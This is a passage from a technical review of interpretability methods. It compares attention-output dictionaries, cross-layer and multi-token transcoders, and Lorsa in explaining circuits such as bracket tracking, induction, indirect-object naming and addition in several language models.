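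The graph takes the attention weights as given, so they explain these in a second step. An attention score is a dot product of a query and a key, and both are sums of features. Leaving out errors and biases, the score from position $t$ to position $s$ is

$$\text{score}_{t,s} = \sum_{p,q} a_p^t\, a_q^s\, \left(W_Q d_p\right)\cdot\left(W_K d_q\right)$$

where $d_p$ and $d_q$ are decoder directions and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to one feature at the current position and one at the source. Once the researchers have found the important pairs, they can trace those features back through the graph in the same way.

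### Brackets and induction

Two smaller circuits show most clearly what each dictionary contributes. The first activates a feature for text inside square brackets, and the second predicts "M" after the second "Web" in "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM."

| Circuit | Feature | Dictionary | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | "[" | MLP, layer 0 | Activates the in-bracket feature |
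| Brackets | "]" | MLP, layer 0 | Suppresses the in-bracket feature |
| Brackets | Inside square brackets | Attention, layer 1 | Adds up the two, mostly through head 1.1 |
| Induction | Current token is "M" | Mostly MLP, layers 0, 1 and 3 | Supplies the information that head 5.1 copies |
| Induction | Current token is "Web" | MLP, layers 0 and 1 | Forms the query at the second "Web" |
| Induction | Previous token was "Web" | Attention, layer 2 | Forms the key at the first "M" |
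| Induction | A capital letter is next by induction | Attention, layer 5 | Raises the logit for "M" |

The bracket circuit works roughly like a running count. Head 1.1 attends to brackets regardless of the current token, and more strongly to nearby ones. Opening brackets add to the in-bracket feature and closing brackets subtract from it, so the feature fires more strongly when brackets are more deeply nested.

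Ge and colleagues tested this on the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". The opening-bracket feature contributes 104% of the in-bracket feature's activation at the "1"s and 103% at the "2". At the "3" it contributes 314%, so other contributions must have cancelled more than two thirds of it. The obvious cause is the closing bracket just before the "3". A weighted sum can track, at least roughly, whether a bracket is still open, so no conjunction is needed here.

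In the induction circuit, a single feature of the layer-0 MLP supplies 35% of the layer-5 feature's activation. Seven others, which represent "M" or single capital letters, add 33%. In both circuits, the MLPs identify tokens first, and attention layers then move or add up the results. This is the reverse of the "river" and "bank" example, where attention moved information that an MLP then combined with the current token.

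Either dictionary alone would miss part of the induction circuit. An attention dictionary has the "previous token was 'Web'" feature, but a trace through it would stop at the early MLPs, which supply most of the token information. Transcoders would identify the "M" and "Web" features and could trace the copying through head 5.1. But they have no feature for what the layer-2 head wrote at "M", and without it a researcher can't describe in features why head 5.1 attended there. (Features of the residual stream could fill that gap, though they wouldn't identify which layer produced the information.)

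Kissane's group found that head 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row have matched. The traced example fits, because "in" comes before "Web" both times, but the most important pairs that Ge and colleagues describe involve only "Web". If the earlier finding holds here, features for "in" should also contribute to the attention score, though perhaps less than those for "Web".

### Different features for each name order

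For the indirect-object task, Ge and colleagues traced one prompt for each order of the names. They describe "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as follows:

1. At "Mary", one feature represents the name and another represents that the previous token was "and". Together they activate a "consecutive entity" feature, which marks the second member of a pair.
2. At the second "John", an induction feature for "and" fires, because "and" followed the first "John". It raises the logit for "and", which would be the wrong prediction here.
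3. At "to", an "association" feature uses this information to look for the second member of a pair.
4. The name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

The second step suggests a simple explanation for the position signal. The features that Kissane's group found for this name order may be ordinary induction features, like the one for "board", because "this token came before 'and' last time" and "'and' is next by induction" describe the same situation. On this account, the model wrongly predicts "and" partway through its computation, and later heads use that prediction as information about where "John" appeared. This would also help explain what induction heads do in the circuit, which Wang and colleagues found unexpected and did not work out.

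The same mechanism can't work when the prompt begins "When Mary and John went", because the token after the first "John" is now "went". According to Ge and colleagues, an attention feature at "went" records that two names joined by "and" have just appeared. At the second "John", an induction feature retrieves this record.

The model needs another way to find "Mary", because it processes that name before "and", so it can't yet mark it as part of a pair. A "centered entity" feature marks the name as a likely main topic of the text, and an association feature at "to" detects that mark.

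So mostly the same heads serve both name orders, but they carry different features. These heads mostly match those in the earlier account, although the lists of S-inhibition heads overlap only partly. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation, which is based on single prompts, non-rigorous. The "and" features have firmer support because Kissane and colleagues found them independently and tested them by intervention, but the centered-entity part has no such support.

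This circuit is harder to divide between the two dictionaries. The previous-token, induction, association and name mover features correspond to known attention heads. Features like those for "John", "and" and "Mary" came mostly from early MLPs in the other two circuits.

The consecutive-entity feature is the most interesting for the comparison because it combines two facts at one position (the current token is "Mary" and the one just before it is "and"). We would expect an MLP to do this, although attention heads and the SAE's threshold could also produce the feature, as they could the "half" feature.

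### How much the MLPs do

Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads and left the MLPs running in all their main experiments. Their measure of a head's "direct" effect on the output included paths through the MLPs in between. Some of the effect they attribute to a head may therefore come from an MLP that processed the head's output.

Their preliminary tests on the MLPs are hard to interpret. The model still did the task well when any single MLP except the first was removed, but it could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first were removed. Perhaps several MLPs do the same job, so losing one doesn't matter. Or perhaps the later heads need roughly normal input to work at all, and removing eleven MLPs disturbs it too much. In that case, we would learn little from the result about this task in particular.

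The importance of the first MLP fits the joint graphs better. In the bracket and induction circuits, layer-0 transcoder features represent the tokens that attention later moves or matches. If they represent names in the same way, removing that MLP would remove information the attention heads need.

The final copying step seems to depend less on MLPs. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by a name mover head's OV matrix and converted the result directly into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time.

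This suggests that the MLPs mainly prepare the tokens, while attention finds and copies the right one. However, the percentages from the joint graphs don't measure what the MLPs add, because a layer-0 feature can supply 35% of an attention feature's activation just by repeating information already in the token's embedding. To measure that, a researcher would have to remove the MLP's features and leave the embedding in place.

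### The same kind of SAE at every site

The joint graphs still use a different tool for each kind of layer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Their attention and MLP features therefore come from different kinds of layer but the same kind of tool.

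"Sparse Feature Circuits" studies how a model makes a verb agree with its subject when other words come in between. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". To find the features responsible, the paper estimates how this preference would change if a feature took the value it has when the subject is "athletes". It keeps the features with a large effect and treats the SAEs' reconstruction errors as separate nodes in the computation graph.

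The resulting circuit has 86 nodes and two pathways. In the first, MLP and embedding features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. The second begins the same way, but features that detect the boundary of the relative clause then help move this information to the end of the clause. Again, MLP features identify a property of a token, and the model has to move the result to where it is used.

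The researchers also grouped ordinary text automatically by the model's behaviour and traced a circuit for each group. The features they found included attention features for induction and succession. In one group, an induction feature detects the pattern "A3 … A" and copies information from the "3". A succession feature then helps turn this into a prediction of "4".

These results suggest that the contrast does not come only from comparing SAEs with transcoders, because similar features appear when the tool is the same. But they are examples, not a count of feature types at each site. The agreement circuit is also far from complete. It scores 0.21 on a scale where 0 means that every feature has its average value and 1 is the full model. The researchers chose a high threshold to keep the circuit small enough to read, and say that circuits of fewer than 100 nodes can explain most of the behaviour.

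Marks and colleagues calculated these scores only from layer 2 onwards because they found that early components usually handle specific tokens. Kissane surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and also found that early attention features mostly concern single tokens and short phrases. In the bracket and induction circuits of Ge and colleagues, the MLP features come from layers 0 to 3, while the induction feature comes from layer 5. Some of the apparent difference between MLP and attention features in these circuits may therefore be a difference between early and later layers.

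## Attribution graphs with and without attention features

Ge and colleagues used separate dictionaries for attention and MLP layers when they traced circuits in GPT-2 Small. Researchers at Anthropic began with transcoders alone and added attention-output features later, so we can compare their graphs from before and after the change. If attention dictionaries find kinds of features that transcoders can't, those features should be missing from the earlier graphs and appear in the later ones.

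### A transcoder that spans layers

An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues predicts the outputs of all the MLPs together. Each feature still belongs to one layer $\ell$, where its encoder reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$, but it has a separate decoder direction for that layer's MLP and for every later one. The feature activations in layer $\ell$ and the predicted MLP output are

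$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In a model with three MLPs, the prediction for the third is a sum over the active features of all three layers. Training minimizes the squared error, added up over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

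The norm covers all of a feature's decoder directions together. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than the plain sum in earlier transcoders is.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

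The extra decoders in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shorten the chains that a researcher has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path in which Copenhagen features only activated more Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1. If the original model has such a chain, the shorter graph misdescribes it. This is one of several reasons to doubt that CLTs faithfully represent the model's mechanism.

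### From a dictionary to a graph

The researchers first ran the model with the CLT in place of every MLP. In the 18-layer model, this replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They had left out tokens that the model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so the test was fairly hard.)

To match the original model more closely in a graph of a single prompt, the replacement model adds back the difference between each real MLP output and the cross-layer transcoder's prediction. It also holds the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values. Its outputs on that prompt then match the original model's exactly.

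The nodes of the resulting attribution graph are the token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route from the decoder directions of $s$ to the encoder direction of $t$. Some routes follow the residual stream at one position, and others pass through the OV circuits of attention heads. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches an error node has to stop there.

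Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence from the embeddings to the predicted token that travels along paths without error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than errors, so a node with some error input still counts in part. On one example prompt, the CLT graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while the graph built with ordinary transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78.

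How a dictionary divides its active features among the layers also affects the scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested a method that allocates them dynamically across layers. Over 100 prompts, with the same budget of 360 active features per token, the method scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than one that allocates them layer by layer.

Neither score measures how well the graph explains attention. With the attention patterns fixed, a graph could score a perfect 1 without explaining why any head attended where it did. Shabalin and Piotrowski also classify the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, which they distinguish from whether the replacement model behaves like the original when run as a whole.

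### What the edges leave out

One feature can affect another at a different position only through attention, and an edge between them combines the effects of all the heads and chains of heads that might be responsible. The number of chains grows quickly with the number of layers between the features. In GPT-2 Small, a signal can pass each attention layer through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, so four layers allow 13⁴ = 28,561 combinations, not counting the different positions the signal could pass through.

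Many of these routes can matter at once. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared CLT graphs for an ordinary GPT-2 and a version trained to attend to fewer tokens. In one example, it took more than 40 heads to account for 80% of the attention-based attribution in the ordinary model, compared with five in the sparse one.

When the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also omits why information moves from one token to another. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues found strong edges from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the predicted token and to "say Sally" features. These edges show the copying step of induction, but the graph doesn't show that the heads attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

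Kissane and colleagues hypothesize that induction features are specific to attention. The "say Sally" features may be a counterexample, because they belong to an MLP dictionary and fire where induction predicts "Sally". But without a test like the "chalkboard" sentences, we can't tell whether they respond to induction in particular or to any prediction of "Sally".

The graph for a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended has a more serious gap. The model correctly answers "B", the option for 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature on the tokens after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that the missing attention computation makes their graphs essentially useless on many prompts.

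### Adding the attention dictionary

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes what happened when the Anthropic team added attention-output SAEs to CLT graphs. The team asks readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

As in earlier work, most of the SAE features were interpretable, including some for induction and succession. In the graphs, they split the bundled edges into steps, and each step through attention had a layer, a position and a feature with example texts. The team found this moderately useful, but less than expected, because the new features often resembled those already in the CLT-only graph or were easy to guess from them.

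An acronym prompt from Ameisen and colleagues helps explain why. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the CLT-only graph, features on "Digital" activate features at the end of the prompt that promote a D in the right place. The researchers interpret this to mean that attention heads write the information into the residual stream and MLPs at the final position amplify it. An attention feature for the middle step would presumably represent something like "D, from 'Digital'", which a reader could infer from the features before and after it.

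This result weakens the claim that the two dictionaries find different kinds of feature, if "kind" means which texts a feature fires on or which tokens it promotes. As the "board" case suggested, a transcoder can learn features for what attention heads have written into the residual stream, such as "'Sally' is next". The result doesn't affect the claim about operations, because a head still had to move the information about "Sally" from an earlier position.

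It is unclear how far the overlap extends. Jermyn and colleagues give only an impression, without a count, and the nodes of a graph are a biased sample. All of them are active on one prompt and most help produce one prediction, so neighbouring features will usually concern the same thing. Features drawn at random from the two dictionaries could differ much more. A researcher could test this by pairing each attention feature with the transcoder feature whose activations correlate best with its own, and reporting the correlations for every layer.

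### Multi-token transcoders

Attention-output SAEs have two further drawbacks for circuit analysis. Different heads may activate the same feature on different prompts, and a feature's activations show only where information arrives. For these reasons, the Anthropic team generally preferred the features of the multi-token transcoder (MTC), which models the information's source, movement and destination together. The team had built the MTC to study whether attention features span several heads, and whether the information that moves is linked to where it moves.

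An MTC takes the residual stream at every position of a text as it enters a layer. It has three parts:

1. An encoder at the source position $s$ decides how strongly feature $i$ fires there, much as in an SAE.
2. A head loading vector mixes the attention patterns of the layer's own heads into one pattern for the feature, and this pattern moves the activation to the destination $t$.
3. A decoder at the destination writes the feature's output.

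With $e_i$ and $u_i$ for the encoder and decoder directions and $r_{i,h}$ for the loading on head $h$, the calculation is

$$f_i(s) = \text{ReLU}\left(e_i \cdot x_s + b_i\right)$$

$$m_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \left( \sum_h r_{i,h}\, A^h_{t,s} + r_{i,0}\, \delta_{t,s} \right) f_i(s), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_i m_i(t)\, u_i + c$$

The optional term $\delta_{t,s}$ equals 1 when the source and destination positions are the same and 0 otherwise. It acts as an extra head in which each position attends only to itself, so the MTC can also imitate the residual connection and MLP-like computation.

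Suppose a "river" feature has an activation of 2 on an earlier word. One head attends to that word with weight 0.8 and another with weight 0.5, and the feature's loadings on these heads are 0.7 and 0.3. The combined weight is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, so the feature's strength after attention is 2 × 0.71 = 1.42. The feature's loadings are the same for every text, but the attention weights change.

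The team trained MTCs with 100,000 features on the 18-layer model. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s or the first break in a repeated pattern of code. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical loadings. Other groups of features with similar loadings seemed to handle delimiters, the current token's place in a sentence, and induction in code.

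Loadings can be negative, and a common type of feature adds its activation at the present token and subtracts its activation at the previous one. The researchers don't know what such features do, but suggest that they detect edges. For example, if a feature fires at 3 on four tokens in a row, with a loading of 1 on the present token and −1 on a head that attends only to the previous one, its output is 3 at the first token, 0 at the next three and −3 just after the run ends, so it marks where the run starts and ends.

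### Present-token features under two training targets

Jermyn and colleagues trained some MTCs to predict the residual stream after the layer and others to predict the attention output alone. When the target was the residual stream, many features attended only to the present token. They interpret these as MLP-like features that take no part in moving information. When the target was the attention output, there were far fewer such features, but some remained.

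This is the most direct evidence so far about the division of labour, because the architecture and the model stay the same while the target changes. It supports the expected contrast, but the remaining features suggest that attention heads also do some purely local computation. The token features that Kissane and colleagues found in early attention layers fit this well.

However, the first half of the result is weaker than it looks, because an MTC has to reproduce the whole stream after a layer, including everything that was there before the layer. A feature that attends only to the current token may reflect something an MLP has computed, or old information passing through unchanged. The SAE in the Pythia-410M comparison also had to reproduce the whole stream, which may be why it had so many single-token features. Training an MTC to reproduce only what the layer adds would distinguish the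 two explanations.

The MTC's form also limits what it can find. It applies its threshold before moving information between tokens, so a single feature can't require both "'river' came earlier" and "this token is 'bank'". We expect MLPs to compute such conjunctions, and the MTC has to approximate them with combinations of features. Jermyn and colleagues also give no numbers for "many" and "many fewer", so the result shows the direction of the difference but not its size.

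### Features that span several heads

Attention superposition is the idea that one unit of attention computation may span several heads, while each head takes part in several units. It is the counterpart of superposition in neurons. To test it, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second type of MTC in which each feature could use only one head. This type usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

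Some loss was inevitable because the single-head version is a restricted case of the full one. But the size of the gap and the poorer features are harder to explain if every unit belongs to one head. The researchers say the result moderately increased their belief in attention superposition.

To test whether attention units span layers, they also trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contain the clearest induction heads, first separately and then together. The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features for the same error. If attention units span layers, single-layer dictionaries will split them, and counts of feature types by layer will be somewhat arbitrary.

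The team also studied what information moves and where it goes by comparing MTC features with features trained only to reconstruct the residual stream and then moved through single heads. The second kind was harder to interpret and performed comparably or worse except at the sparsest settings. So the features that best describe the contents of a position may not best describe what attention moves.

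### Lorsa: a transcoder for attention

The Anthropic team had first tried a more ambitious approach, training a wide attention layer to imitate the original, with each head meant to be one interpretable unit. They found some heads for induction and simple word associations, but the results were messy and they couldn't solve the training difficulties. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduced a working version of a similar idea, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), on Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Lorsa comes from largely the same group as the joint graphs for GPT-2 Small.

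Lorsa takes the attention layer's input and predicts its output, as a transcoder does for an MLP. Each of its heads reads a single direction $v_i$ at the source and writes a single direction $o_i$ at the destination:

$$\tilde{z}_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} A^{q(i)}_{t,s}\left(v_i \cdot x_s\right), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_{i\, \in\, \text{top } K} \tilde{z}_i(t)\, o_i$$

Here $q(i)$ is the query-key circuit that head $i$ uses. Groups of heads share a circuit, because a separate full-sized one for each head would require too many parameters and smaller circuits performed much worse. Each attention layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads. For each layer, Lorsa has about 6,000 heads that share 96 query-key circuits, and it keeps the 64 most active heads on each token.

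An MTC uses the model's attention patterns and selects features at the source position. Lorsa learns its own attention patterns and selects heads at the destination position, after the information has arrived. Lorsa can therefore represent where a unit attends without relying on the original heads, which neither an MTC nor an attention-output SAE can do.

One Lorsa head closely resembles the "board" feature. It performs induction for the word "you", and its query-key circuit mainly matches the current token X to an earlier "you" that came after X, where X may be "thank", "with" or "do". In the original model, two heads in layer 5 contribute almost equally to this induction. About 25% of Lorsa's units span more than one original head, which is some evidence for attention superposition from a different method.

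The researchers also found heads for succession, copy suppression, abbreviations and the previous token. In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads attend from all the later tokens in a passage to topic words, such as words about the presidency. Kissane and colleagues found much the same families with SAEs. A language model scored how well descriptions of the units predict their behaviour. Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 layer-by-layer comparisons and SAEs in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. A later version of the paper adds induction heads that work on characters within tokens.

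Lorsa, like a transcoder, is trained to predict outputs from inputs, yet it finds induction and moved-context features, as attention-output SAEs do. The features that researchers associate with attention therefore don't depend on using an SAE. A proper test would still need counts of the features in each family, because the researchers searched for several of the known families.

Most Lorsa heads in these dictionaries were inactive, and so were most features in the matching attention SAEs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) sharply reduced the number of dead Lorsa parameters by starting training from the directions that the original heads use.

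### An arithmetic example

Addition is a rare case where Lorsa and a CLT have both been applied to nearly the same problem, although in different models. On "36+62=", the important Lorsa heads in Llama-3.1-8B each move partial information about one number to the end of the prompt. Three heads cover the first number: one responds if it is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

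Ameisen and colleagues found CLT features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that combine facts about both numbers in the prompt "36+59=". One group fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. The researchers call these lookup-table features, and the model needs an intermediate step of this kind.

Before its threshold, a feature's activation is a sum of contributions from the two numbers. Write $p(x, y)$ for that sum. Then

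$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

If a feature fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive (taking the threshold as zero). At least one term on the right must also be positive, so the feature also fires on 1+3 or 2+4. The model therefore can't compute a general feature for "the sum is 5" in one step, but it can first detect particular pairs and then combine those detectors.

The team tested the lookup path by reversing features in the original model. Reversing the feature for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones place but kept the tens digit. Reversing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, but the same logic predicts 92, so this explanation is incomplete.

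Here the two dictionaries differ roughly as the architecture suggests. The attention units carry facts about single numbers, and the transcoder features combine those facts. However, the difference could come from comparing Llama with Haiku, and ruling that out would require using both tools on one model.

### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University research team that developed Lorsa, has since built the tools for such a study. Its complete replacement models use transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa for the attention layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, can generate attribution graphs with both transcoders and Lorsa for the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

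The graphs show Lorsa heads as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a Lorsa head shows the source tokens that contributed to it and the query and key features that made it attend to them. For one layer, Neuronpedia lists a dictionary of about 16,000 Lorsa heads, with 64 active per token.

The two kinds of node can look similar. Neuronpedia labels one Lorsa head in the last layer 'say "replace"', and the head promotes "replacement", "substitution" and a Chinese word for "replace". The same label could also fit one of the late transcoder features that Ameisen and colleagues describe, which also promote particular words. To tell them apart, we would have to look at where the information came from.

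Lin and colleagues give no replacement or completeness scores for these graphs and no counts of feature types, so they don't provide a fair comparison. A researcher could use their release to make one by tracing a large and varied set of prompts, then measuring how often Lorsa heads attend only to the current token and how much of each transcoder feature's input comes from Lorsa heads.

Training choices will affect any such counts. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, a guide to the software, recommends initializing Lorsa with the original model's attention weights. This helps Lorsa approximate the layer, but the learned units may stay closer to the original heads than they would from a random start.

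### Why a head attends where it does

Query-key attribution explains an attention pattern by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key features. Neither an attention-output SAE nor an MLP transcoder explains the pattern by itself. Ge and colleagues used query-key attribution on the indirect-object task. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added it to attribution graphs, along with a measure of how much each head contributes to each edge.

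That measure needs features between every pair of neighbouring layers, so that no edge can run through a chain of heads. Kamath and colleagues considered MTCs and attention-output SAEs, but found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. They instead chose SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so this form of Anthropic's fuller account of attention used neither attention-output SAEs nor transcoders. This choice loses the linear effects through MLPs that transcoders provide.

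In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" seemed to attend to it both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in these heads' attention computation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The heads therefore match tokens partly by meaning, as in the fuzzy induction of the "board" case.

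Jermyn and colleagues tried a more direct approach, training pairs of query and key features to reproduce attention patterns. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the method's performance, however many features they allowed. Some matched surnames, and others matched syllables that begin with C or K. The method still reproduced the patterns poorly at reasonable sparsity, so the dominance of induction features doesn't mean that attention mostly performs induction.

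Query-key attribution explains attention scores more fully than it explains attention weights. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token because the others had low scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at those other positions, but they have no automatic way to find which positions matter.

Their most important case for the division of labour is the question of whether a banana is yellow. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Two sets of heads compare the stated colour with the banana through their attention. The team had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. When features for "yellow" interact with features for "banana", they raise the attention score of what the team calls concordance heads and lower that of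 discordance heads. With "red", the effects are reversed. The heads then write features for a plausible property or a discordant statement, which lead to the answer.

To test this, the researchers left "yellow" in the text but suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No".

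This is a conjunction across two positions, and the QK circuit computes it before any MLP receives the result. With attention fixed, a graph would show mostly similar inputs from "banana" in both versions and would not explain why the outcomes differ. A researcher could then easily conclude that an MLP makes the comparison. The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", using a feature for numbers that are 5 apart. Again, there is no clear evidence that the model calculates the sum first.

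## Transcoder features that copy single MLP neurons

In the banana example, a graph built from transcoders could attribute to an MLP a comparison that attention heads make. A transcoder may also misrepresent how the MLP works, because its training rewards any way of matching the MLP's outputs with few active features. A token-lookup feature is therefore evidence about MLPs only if the MLP does the lookup too. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 13 publicly available transcoders to test whether transcoder features correspond to anything in the MLP itself.

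### One neuron, two candidate features

All 13 transcoders imitate MLPs from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, which use gated neurons. (GPT-2 Small, where researchers found the citation and year features, has plain ones.) A gated neuron $i$ takes two readings of its input $x$ and multiplies them:

$$g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x, \qquad a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i$$

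The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. A strong activation therefore usually requires a positive $g_i$, and is then close to the product $g_i u_i$. Its sign then matches that of $u_i$, which can be positive or negative. If $g_i$ is 3, the activation is about 6 when $u_i$ is 2 and about −6 when $u_i$ is −2. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output direction, so these two activations push the residual stream in opposite directions.

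Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units. When the two readings are similar in size, the positive unit responds mainly to the input direction $w^{\text{up}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$, and the negative unit to $w^{\text{up}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$, up to sign. These directions are nearly at right angles, so the two units can respond to unrelated things. On each token, they keep only the most active units in a layer, usually 32, 64 or 128, and set the rest to zero. The pruned MLP then works like a transcoder but needs no training.

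A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder point in nearly the same directions as those of a single MLP neuron. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.7 is far above chance but not an exact match. In most of the transcoders, the matching features form a visibly separate cluster, but the natural cutoff varies between 0.6 and 0.9.

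### How common neuron features are

Shabalin and Piotrowski report two shares for each transcoder, one of the dictionary and one of the features active on ordinary text. The table shows six of the 13, with a threshold of 0.7:

| Transcoder for | Dictionary, second half of layers | Active features, first half | Active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser version) | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
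| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B (cross-layer) | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

Neuron features make up more than half of the active features in the later layers for 7 of the 13 transcoders. Their share usually rises with depth, but it falls in two transcoders. In Gemma 3 4B, it rises from near zero in the earliest layers to over 50% about halfway through the model. Attribution graphs show a similar trend. Neuron features make up at most about a third of the feature nodes in the first third of the layers, but at least 40% in the last third for eight of the nine transcoders tested this way.

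Neuron features make up a much larger share of the activity than of the dictionary because they fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. This affects any count of feature types. Dunefsky and colleagues drew features at random from a dictionary, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens counted as much as one that fires constantly. A count weighted by activity could give quite different proportions of token and context features, and in late layers neuron features would make up most of it.

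### Training again from a different start

If a feature reflects something in the MLP, a second transcoder trained on the same data should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if its encoder and decoder similarities to a feature in the other transcoder were both above 0.7.

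The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units after the split by sign. With 32,000 features and a TopK rule, about 9,800 features were stable, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 were stable, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. Roughly 1% of the non-neuron features in this larger dictionary were stable, so making the dictionary 30 times larger mostly added features that another training run would not reproduce.

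However, the result depends on the training method. A transcoder trained with JumpReLU had about 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 stable ones, out of 262,000 features in total. At least four fifths of the stable features therefore don't copy a neuron, and the paper doesn't explain them. This weakens its broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to the MLP, especially since most of the 13 public transcoders also use JumpReLU.

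Incomplete training may cause some of the instability. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoders of neuron features ended up almost unrelated to their random starting directions, while the encoders of other features kept a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. Features that keep so much of a random start will differ between runs. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction. The number of features that look like neurons therefore depends partly on how the encoders are initialized.

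The same pattern appeared in an SAE trained on the layer's MLP output, where 83.4% of neuron features recurred in a second run but only 1.2% of the others did. This comparison has no direct equivalent for attention-output SAEs because, unlike neurons, the components of a head's output don't each pass through a nonlinearity that would make them natural units.

### What the Jacobian test measures

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example of a transcoder that produces the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. The example is especially relevant to lookup features. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to treat its claims as preliminary.

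The layer to be imitated computes the absolute value of each input number separately. Olah trained a transcoder on its inputs and outputs, and included one input, $p$, far more often than chance would. This input is 1 in its first three numbers and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature of the form

$$p \times \text{ReLU}\left(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b\right)$$

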